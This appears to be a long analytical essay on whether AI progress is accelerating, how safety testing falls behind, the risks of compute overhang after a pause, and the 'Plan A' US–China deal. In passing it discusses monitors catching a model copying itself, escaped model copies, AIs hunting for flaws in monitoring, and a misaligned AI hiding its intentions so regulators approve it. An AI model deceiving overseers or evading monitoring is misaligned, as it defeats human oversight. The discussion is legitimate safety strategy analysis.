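The sevenfold figure somewhat exaggerates the change. Loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, a drop that would take half a year even at the new rate, and then hardly moved for almost three years. The slow line averages that early fall with the long plateau, so the 2026 change looks partly like the end of the plateau. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simple explanation: OpenAI had trouble making its pretraining runs larger for about two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. Human effort could account for all of that, which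 makes the record weak evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. It is still good evidence that capabilities can jump, because people outside OpenAI had the same few months to react whatever the cause.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real, but that loss leaves out at least half the picture because it reflects only the first stage of training. In an example from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Most of the difference came from reinforcement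 learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

### Has AI progress jumped already?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A site as large as Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in under three days if its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. So the size of the final training run did not keep people from building these models earlier. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that researchers need it for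 experiments.

OpenAI had a similar experience a year before. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company was getting more from reinforcement learning than from larger pretraining runs. Capabilities jumped without a bigger training run, but the jump depended on a source of improvement that still used little compute. Epoch AI expected that compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year before taking up most of the budget.

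Whether AI is already speeding up its own development is less clear. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and thought that help from AI was probably an important cause. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have had to work from a graph. dprkay redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that it fits a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier rate.

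The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a less dramatic explanation for recent accelerations in AI progress in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. Nobody credits AI assistants for the first speedup, because they were not good enough at the time, so the second may just be Anthropic catching up with the same technique. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. If AI progress had sped up across the board, that measure should have sped up too.

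The clearest single jump was in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In June Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. A company that had planned its defences around the trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than it expected. Mythos may also have been much larger than its predecessors, in which case hardware explains some of the jump.

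Google DeepMind took a calmer view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assuming that if inputs such as compute and research effort grew smoothly, AI would not skip from chatbots to full automation. Taken literally, that assumption has held up well. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose by 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026, and no new record beat the previous one by as much as three. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 46%, a very quick improvement, but one people could observe as it happened.

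The assumption that capability rises smoothly with inputs is less reassuring than it used to be, because it doesn't cover how fast the inputs themselves can grow. If automated researchers multiply research effort by 900, the rise in capability can be smooth relative to effort and still look like a single jump to regulators who meet twice a year.

### Why safety tests fall behind

Companies test their safeguards on the models they have. For example, they check whether a monitor detects the current model trying to copy itself, then rely on that monitor until the next test. If they test every six months and the pace of progress triples, each test has to hold for eighteen months of ordinary progress, and a company would have to test every two months to keep its old margin. In Forethought's faster scenario, three years of progress happen in four months, which is nine times the usual speed, so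 a six-month interval would cover four and a half years of ordinary progress.

More frequent tests would help, but a test that takes two months to design and run cannot happen every three weeks. Testers also have to keep inventing harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Automated testers could do part of the work, but the company would then depend on AIs to check AIs when it had little experience with either.

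Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, rather than on fixed intervals, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If the limits were 0.02 apart in loss, OpenAI would have reached one about every eleven months at its old rate of progress and would reach one every six or seven weeks at its new rate, so checks would become more frequent as progress sped up. But loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a model could improve as much as o3 did without crossing any limit.

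Hardware controls would not make up for late tests. Forethought cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what might follow from a millionfold gain in efficiency, equivalent to about six years of progress at the recent rate. A company that began with 30,000 automated researchers thinking at 30 times human speed could end up with 30 million, each more capable and thinking at 120 times human speed. Inspectors could not detect this change by counting chips, because the number would stay the same. Forethought concludes that governments would also have to monitor companies' research and evaluate the most powerful systems they use internally.

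### Does an early start slow a software explosion?

An early start would still slow a software explosion, because there would be fewer chips to run experiments and automated researchers. If each tenfold cut in compute makes research 40% slower, a hundredfold cut leaves it at 36% of its full speed. Five years of growth at the recent rate would increase compute a hundredfold. Building AI five years earlier might therefore stretch one year of explosive progress into almost three, restoring most of the testing time lost to a tripling of speed.

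An early AI might also have less room to improve. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, about 10,000 times as many as a human brain needs to learn what it knows. If developers did it with 10²⁷, they would already have used up a tenfold efficiency gain, so later software improvements would add about one year's worth less progress.

Both points favour building sooner, but they help only if people can use the slower explosion to improve containment. A company that reached full automation in 2027 with poor monitoring would have three years of very rapid progress to fix it, whereas a company that got there in 2032 would first have had five years at the ordinary pace to improve its monitoring. The choice also looks different if gw is right about OpenAI, because the sharpest acceleration on record would then have followed two years in which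 progress stalled and unused improvements accumulated.

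## Does pausing AI lead to a jump when the pause ends?

A government that ordered a pause would deliberately create conditions similar to OpenAI's two slow years, which OpenAI did not choose. Chip factories would probably keep running during the pause. Critics of pausing fear that the resulting overhang would lead to several years' worth of progress in the months after the pause ended. They think steady progress is safer, even though it brings powerful AI sooner.

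The critics are right only if chips accumulate during the pause, developers can quickly turn those chips into better AI, and the resulting burst of progress is more dangerous than the steady progress it replaces. People usually argue about the first two conditions and take the third for granted.

### Catching up or carrying on

In 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman set out two simplified models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up with the underlying trend of progress as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause delays everything afterwards by its own length.

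Suppose that a two-year pause begins at the start of 2027, and that developers who catch up take a year to do it. The table gives capability in years of ordinary progress.

| Start of year | No pause | Progress catches up | Progress resumes at its old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2031 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If progress catches up to where it would have been without a pause, developers make three years of progress during 2029. An AI one unit ahead of today's would have arrived at the start of 2028 without a pause. With the pause, it arrives about four months into 2029, which is 16 months later, but people have only four months instead of twelve to study the systems that lead up to it. If catching up took only six months, developers would have to move at five times the ordinary speed. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, the same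 AI arrives in 2030, and people still have twelve months to study the systems before it.

The choice of model also matters to a company considering pausing alone. If it can catch up later, it loses its lead only temporarily, but if it resumes at the old rate, it stays two years behind where it would have been.

Stein-Perlman thought AI progress would partly catch up after a pause, but said he did not know how much. Full catch-up seems unlikely because developers learn from each training run. A team will do better on a run of 10²⁸ operations if it did one of 10²⁷ the year before. Better products also bring in money for more chips.

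A jump happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or fails, so Stein-Perlman advised anyone proposing a limit on training compute to plan what comes after it. For example, the limit could rise gradually, or safety audits could replace it.

### What happened with other technologies

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for past cases in which a technology's progress stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while an important input to it kept improving. If overhang is common, such a technology should improve unusually fast after the interruption and then return to its old trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries on costs and production and the other with 21 case studies of technological progress.

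The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid progress followed. Even then the record did not quite reach its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Few people had put much money into breaking it, so a comparable advance might have reached a more valuable technology sooner.

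Progress in optical cables fits the expected curve better, with a plateau followed by a jump back to the trend. But the plateau came from a technical difficulty, not an outside event. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the next generation of cable, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed at times until physicists invented a new design.

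Heninger also considered bans. Prohibition stopped legal alcohol production in the United States from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. He found no comparable prices from before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In 1974, scientists agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments. They replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, so the ban never fully ended.

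His tentative explanation was that governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and that investors and talented people leave a field once its future looks doubtful. Makers of the input may also cut back when they lose a major customer. He concluded that overhang was possible but should not be the default expectation.

Several readers were unconvinced. One cited the naval treaty that followed the Washington conference of 1921–22, under which the great powers stopped building new fleets of battleships until the agreement lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving during that time. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier, then built 27 more large ones and many escorts. Counting an escort as 30% of a large carrier, the reader calculated that the fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2, more than eightfold.

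Heninger looked for a surge in the great powers' navies after the naval treaty ended. He found some sign of one in the American navy, perhaps one in the Italian navy, and none in the others. He did not trust the data, which mixed warships with supply vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. A naval history writer objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that it would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945 if there had been neither a treaty nor a war.

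That objection seems right about the ships, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Governments might well abandon an AI pause because war broke out or they caught a rival cheating. They would then spend as much as they could on AI, whatever the peacetime trend had been.

The historical search is moderately good evidence against automatic catch-up. Although it covers several hundred graphs, the evidence is limited because few of those technologies had been interrupted from outside. The land speed record also relied on jet engines, which had a large market of their own. Airlines and air forces bought them whether or not anyone was racing cars, so the relevant question for AI is who would keep buying chips during a pause.

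### Would chips keep improving during a pause?

An online essay published in 2024 argued that a pause mainly buys time, if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it, and that opponents give too much weight to a secondary effect, the rush afterwards. According to the essay, this rush would probably be limited because a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that AI progress depends on. Chip companies would spend less on research and new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the delayed work would have to be done in sequence, so developers could not do it all on the day the pause ended.

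According to the essay, the harm from an overhang also depends on how quickly developers use it up. If going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take two years without a pause, but developers rush through it in six months after one, safety researchers lose 18 months of work with the most informative models. If developers still need two years despite the accumulated chips, researchers lose none of that time. The author doubted that anyone could use up a large overhang in months.

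One reader replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. He supposed that Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms improved at least as quickly, the effective gain would be 4,096-fold. If companies also doubled their spending every year, the first training run after the pause would use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

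The reader's estimate is almost certainly too high. At the current doubling time of nine months, the world's compute grows 16-fold in three years, and this already includes growth in spending. His figures for chips and spending together imply 512-fold growth, which would require one training run to use a far larger share of the world's chips than before. He also assumed algorithms would keep improving at full speed during the pause, which is plausible only if the pause covers just the largest training runs.

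His argument about demand was stronger. Most chips are not used to train frontier models, and people would keep using existing AI. The author had taken the GPU shortage at the time as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious if they lost their biggest customers. But manufacturers facing the chip shortage that Epoch AI expects would have good reason to keep building for customers during a ban on training.

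The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on the kind of pause. A ban on training runs above a certain size would probably let most of the expected hardware accumulate. A pause that also stopped companies from selling AI services would remove much of the reason to make the chips, but it would be far more expensive and harder to agree on. Another reader of the essay thought governments could realistically hope only for the narrower kind, which he estimated would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

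### Gan's model of risk after a pause

Faster progress after a pause is not necessarily more dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that pauses during the last stretch before very powerful AI. Over that stretch, capability, F, rises from 0, where AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control.

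Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Part of it is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability. An AI that might turn against its developers has twice as many opportunities in two months as in one. The rest is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's main model it depends on how far capability rises and not on how long the rise takes. The total is

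hazard per month = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard at the current capability, v is the speed at which capability is rising, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.386 gives a 75% probability. If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero and only the hazards of operating (the state hazard) and advancing (the step hazard) remain. A company that moves twice as fast then spends half as long with each dangerous model, which halves the state hazard. It still takes the same steps, so the step hazard does not change.

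A pause adds danger while the company waits, because it is still operating its current model. But the company has more chips when it resumes, so it passes through the later and more dangerous levels faster. In simplified notation, Gan's equation for the change in cumulative hazard is

ΔH = δ × h(F\*) − ∫ h(F) × t₀′(F) × [1 − 1/m(F)] dF.

The first term is the hazard added by waiting for δ months at capability F\*. The integral, from F\* to 1, is the hazard avoided after the pause. In the integral, t₀′(F) is the time per unit of capability that the company would have spent at level F without a pause, and m(F) is how many times faster it passes that level after a pause. Step hazard cancels out.

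In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. A one-year pause therefore quadruples the company's compute and doubles its speed at the moment it resumes. For a pause at the very start,

m = 1 + 1/2^(t/12),

where t is the month in which the company would have reached that level without pausing. The advantage shrinks from twofold at first to about 1.35-fold at the end, because the company has by then made up much of the lost time. It finishes after 23.2 months instead of 18, so a 12-month pause delays the final model by only 5.2 months. In Stein-Perlman's terms, it catches up a little more than halfway.

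Waiting a year at the start adds only 0.028 to cumulative hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. Passing the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. Cumulative hazard therefore falls from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 70.3%, even though safety research has achieved nothing.

This reverses the usual worry, because the reduction in risk comes entirely from the accumulated chips. If compute had not grown during the pause, the company would have resumed at its old speed, and the pause would only have added 0.028 of hazard. The probability of catastrophe would have risen slightly, to 75.7%.

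The timing of the pause matters much more than its effect on speed. Gan finds that a 12-month pause no longer helps if it begins after month 12.8. The table applies the same equation to two other starting dates.

| Pause begins | Hazard added while waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Month 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 70% |
| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
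| Month 15.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 83% |

By month 15.1 the company has covered half the range of capability, and at full speed it would cover the other half in under three months. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in that second half. A company that stops at the halfway point spends a year operating a model about 20 times as hazardous as the first one.

A continuous slowdown has a similar problem. Gan also simulates a cap that cuts capability research from 50% of the company's compute to 7.7%, so the whole passage takes 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the cap raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with its most dangerous models as well as its safest ones.

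### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgements, not estimates. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that other forecasters have put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that median risks in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. With the rest of the scenario unchanged, the early pause removes about an eighth of the cumulative hazard, however large that hazard is, so it would reduce a 10% risk to about 8.8%.

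The even split of danger between operating and advancing is also an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If all the danger came from operating models, the early pause would lower a 75% risk by about ten points. If it all came from advancing, the pause would make no difference. When Gan doubles the length of the passage to 36 months, the benefit falls to 2.3 points, and a 12-month pause helps if it starts before month 30.

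The scenario also assumes that the danger ends once the company reaches the final model. That is reasonable if that model is under control and can help secure its successors. If it stays dangerous for years, there is much less reason to reach it quickly.

The 4.7-point benefit is small compared with what useful safety research could achieve. Gan sets the productivity of that research to match another of the AI Futures Project's guesses, that about a year of careful regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. On that assumption, a 12-month pause near the start that moves the freed compute into safety research leaves a risk of about 20%. The case for an early pause therefore depends mainly on how people use the time. The calculation that assumes safety research is useless mostly shows that accumulated chips need not cancel the benefit.

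### When catching up adds danger

Gan's result changes if hurrying makes each step more dangerous. Safety tests fall behind when progress speeds up, so developers may build the next model on top of a flaw nobody noticed.

To allow for this, let the monthly hazard of advancing be k × v^b instead of k × v. A company moving at speed v takes 1/v months to gain one unit of capability, so the hazard per unit is

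k × v^b ÷ v = k × v^(b−1).

With b equal to 1, speed cancels out, as in Gan's main model. If b is 2, a company that moves twice as fast doubles the danger of every step. In general, a company that passes a level m times as fast as before multiplies the step hazard there by m^(b−1) and divides the state hazard by m. The equation for the pause gains a third term:

ΔH = waiting − saving + ∫ g(F) × [m(F)^(b−1) − 1] dF,

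where g(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability at the speed the company would have had without a pause. Applying this to Gan's scenario, with the same 75% risk at full speed, gives the following results for a 12-month pause at the start.

| b | Extra hazard from faster steps | Total change in cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 | 70.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | −0.04 | 73.9% |
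| 1.64 | 0.17 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.29 | +0.11 | 77.7% |
| 3 | 0.70 | +0.53 | 85.2% |

The pause stops helping when b is about 1.64. At that value, doubling the speed of progress makes each step about 56% more dangerous. Nobody has measured b for AI. It seems likely to be above 1 because testing takes time, but it is hard to say whether b is closer to 1.2 or 2.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study the same question for technology in general. They point out that stopping technological progress is not safe once a risky technology exists. Faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner, or by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

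The paper's conclusion has a limit, which the business essay *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", meaning that each increase in speed adds more danger than the one before, faster growth makes the transition itself riskier. The safest speed is then finite, but still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

The formula above gives the same answer. If operating and advancing are equally dangerous at the old speed, their combined hazard at any level is proportional to 1/m + m^(b−1), which is lowest when

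m = (1 ÷ (b − 1))^(1/b).

If b is 1.5, the safest speed is about 1.6 times the old speed, so a moderate acceleration after a pause still reduces risk. If b is 2, the old speed was already the safest, and any speeding up to catch up adds risk. If b is 3, the company was going too fast before it paused.

Gan accepts that a rapid catch-up could add risk in this way, and notes that Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. But the added danger comes from speed, which a government can limit without banning progress. If it lets developers resume at their old pace, instead of using all the chips they have accumulated, the step hazard stays the same. The company then loses the benefit of passing quickly through the dangerous levels, and the pause is worthwhile only if safety research has made those levels safer.

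### How large a jump would current proposals allow?

The pauses in these arguments last years, but AI companies are discussing much shorter waits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He does want a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

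If compute doubles every nine months, it grows by about 17% in 60 days and 26% in 90. Under Gan's square-root rule, research would therefore be 8% to 12% faster after a complete halt of 60 to 90 days. Even if b were 2, each step would at first be only 8% to 12% more dangerous.

The real effect should be smaller still, because the proposal would let developers keep training models and doing research with older ones, so few chips would lie idle. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The delay grows over time because developers have to wait before using each new model to speed up work on the next.

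Gan's nearest equivalent is a rule that makes companies do their research with older models. Its main danger is a longer time spent with the most dangerous models, not a jump at the end, because it slows development most in the last stretch, when models improve fastest. With a very long lag of 21 months, Gan finds that the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, and lowers it by 6.8 points if safety research works as well as in the main scenario. A 90-day wait should have a much smaller effect in either direction.

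Anthropic has begun with less than Amodei proposes for everyone. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026) considers this wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would add 84 days in total.

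The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). This is a small example of a pause on training while research continues. From its modelling of such pauses, Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On that estimate, developers recover more than nine tenths of the lost time. They could therefore plausibly catch up almost completely after a short pause in training, but a few weeks is too little time for a large jump to build up.

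A longer slowdown could lead to a large jump when it ends. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities and move the rest to customers and safety research. It estimates that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the paper's example of a company without a cap, capability research takes 64% of compute. If a government lifted the cap all at once after a year, the company could return to that 64% share, and its stock of chips would have grown 2.5-fold in the meantime. Its compute for capability research would rise about 11-fold overnight.

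Customers would have been using that compute during the year and would not want to give it up. But a company that expected a decisive advantage over its rivals could break its commitments to customers or buy its way out of them. Raising the cap in steps, with safety tests between them, would spread the increase over many months if the government still had the authority to enforce the cap.

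## Is it safer to hold back chips or algorithms?

A cap like Larsen and Dean's slows research but leaves chip factories running. Governments could instead limit the supply of chips and let researchers keep improving algorithms. The choice affects how much overhang builds up. If a limit on research fails, developers can immediately use all the chips made in the meantime, whereas if a limit on chips fails, they first have to build factories and data centres, which takes much longer. But if only chips are limited, better algorithms will make an escaped copy of an AI easier to run on existing machines.

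### A deal that lets chips accumulate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for holding back algorithms while compute grows. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Even if it did happen, he cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15%.

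Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains the inspection system in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training larger models under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs would then spend several years working on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

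Companies could still look for better algorithms, but they would have to publish almost all their research, and governments would decide which discoveries were too dangerous to use. Publication itself is expected to slow research down, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy straight away.

### Why prefer larger models to new designs?

Kokotajlo suspects that enlarging a model of a familiar design adds only a little risk, while a new design can break the methods people use to monitor and align it. One of his examples is the chain of thought, the text in which current models work through a problem before answering. People and other AIs can read it for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in strings of numbers instead, which researchers call "neuralese", might be more efficient but would leave much less to read.

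Spare chips would also help developers use methods that are safe but inefficient. Suppose a readable model needs ten times as much compute as an unreadable one. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year, as in the early years of the plan, can make up the difference in about 17 months, while one with a fixed stock of chips can run only a tenth as many copies of the model. Kokotajlo adds that governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm.

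The argument is convincing about chains of thought, but it doesn't show that larger models are safe in general. A larger training run can lower pretraining loss just as a better algorithm can, so unplanned abilities like OpenAI's sudden success in mathematics could appear under either approach. However, fewer computers could run an escaped copy of a larger model.

### How fast would things go if the deal broke down?

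Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material that a city piles up while it holds off a fire. He is concerned about a software intelligence explosion that begins after the deal fails. In the plan's scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after 2034. It reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033 and about 10,000 times its 2030 level by 2040.

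If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the explosion's speed by a, then after n such increases since 2030 the explosion goes a^n times as fast as it would have gone in 2030. Davidson attributes a value of a = 5 to the AI Futures Project. With two tenfold increases by 2033, the explosion would go 5² = 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks. With four by 2040, it would go 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600, and would take less than a day.

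Small changes in *a* matter a lot because the formula squares it. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast, and 100 times as much would make it ten times as fast. This is the square-root rule that Gan also used. The guesses of the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* imply a smaller speedup, about 1.7 times for ten times the compute. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under each assumption.

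| Speed-up from ten times the compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 25 times as fast: 2 weeks | 600 times as fast: 14 hours |
| 3.2-fold (square root) | 10 times as fast: 5 weeks | 100 times as fast: 4 days |
| 1.7-fold (*AI 2027* interviews) | 3 times as fast: 4 months | 8 times as fast: 7 weeks |

The shortest times are hard to believe because, as a reader of Davidson's post pointed out, some experiments take a fixed time however many chips a company has. If a year of research includes 18 days of unavoidable waiting, it can't take less than 18 days. The times also depend on an assumption about the growth in compute. At the recent rate, compute would grow only 16-fold in three years, and the explosion in 2033 would be between four and seven times as fast under the top two rows of the table. But even the slowest case for 2040 leaves seven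 weeks to do a year's safety testing.

Davidson says how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster could raise that risk by at most one percentage point. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion and the risk were 10%, the accumulated chips could make the world far more dangerous by allowing one.

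The plan would also create a software overhang. Researchers would publish algorithms that governments then banned, and a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. If these algorithms made AI ten times as efficient, a country with 100 times its old stock of chips could run 1,000 times as many copies of the same AI. Sharing research and chips widely would increase the number of companies and countries able to make such a jump. Each would have some reason to move first if it feared another was about to.

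### Destroying the new chips

Plan A addresses this problem by letting each side destroy the other's new data centres, an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Manufacturers would design the chips to stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres within China's reach, in a place like Mongolia, while China would build in a place like Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize or destroy its rival's machines without firing missiles at the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck their own chips before letting a rival capture them.

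The aim is to return both countries to the hardware they had before the deal. Kokotajlo described the arrangement to Lawfare as a fail-safe, and said the rest of the plan could go ahead without it, but at greater risk. Even if it worked perfectly, it would restore only the old stock of chips. Researchers would still know everything they had learned since 2030, so a new race could start further ahead than the old one.

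Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect a violation in time, because a very fast intelligence explosion might be over within the several days they could take. The country breaking the deal might also copy its models and discoveries to another site before its data centres were destroyed. It could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring system, so he proposes that AIs everywhere refuse to do such work.

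Kokotajlo proposes publishing logs from the research data centres as the work happens. A company audited once a month has a month to cheat between visits, but with live logs, rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm immediately. This seems a good defence against a reckless company. It would be less reliable against a government that had tampered with the equipment producing the logs, although a sudden gap in the logs would be a warning.

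Davidson also doubts that a rival could destroy the chips quickly enough. A government might secretly disable the shut-off mechanism or send troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own sites. This arrangement gets harder if a third power catches up. Europe might put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, but then neither America nor China could stop Europe without the other. Kokotajlo recommends using both the coded messages and the vulnerable locations, so that defeating one would not be enough. He has no complete answer for several powers, and expects hard bargaining over who could destroy what.

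### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would destroy the chips. Nuclear deterrence discourages countries from attacking because they expect retaliation, whereas Plan A needs a country to attack when its rival cheats, even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. The country would also have to destroy its rival's chip factories and robots to prevent it from rebuilding quickly. By then, those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

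The sacrifice might not help the country that made it, because the cheating country would already be ahead and might have saved its best model. In the plan's scenario for 2040, China has just over half as much compute as the United States. If both sides lost their new machines and kept only reserves equal to what they held before the deal, China would have a tenth as much. Its leaders would need to be very afraid of misaligned AI to accept that.

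Kokotajlo replies in 80,000 Hours that the cost of destroying chips is meant to be huge, because otherwise governments could threaten to do it over a tariff. He thinks they would accept that cost if they feared something worse, such as losing control of AI or falling under a rival's power. If they weren't afraid enough to do so, the evidence would probably suggest that the risk was moderate, and the world would at least have had several more years to prepare.

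That reply works only if governments judge the danger roughly correctly, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something unsafe. A misaligned AI that hid its intentions would cause this mistake. To get around political hesitation, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies, and people would be giving AI control of weapons as part of a plan to contain it.

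Governments might also use the threat, which is meant as a safeguard against AI, as a weapon in ordinary disputes. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that a country could destroy everyone's compute because its own economy depended less on compute than others did. Leaders would know about this risk when deciding whether to sign.

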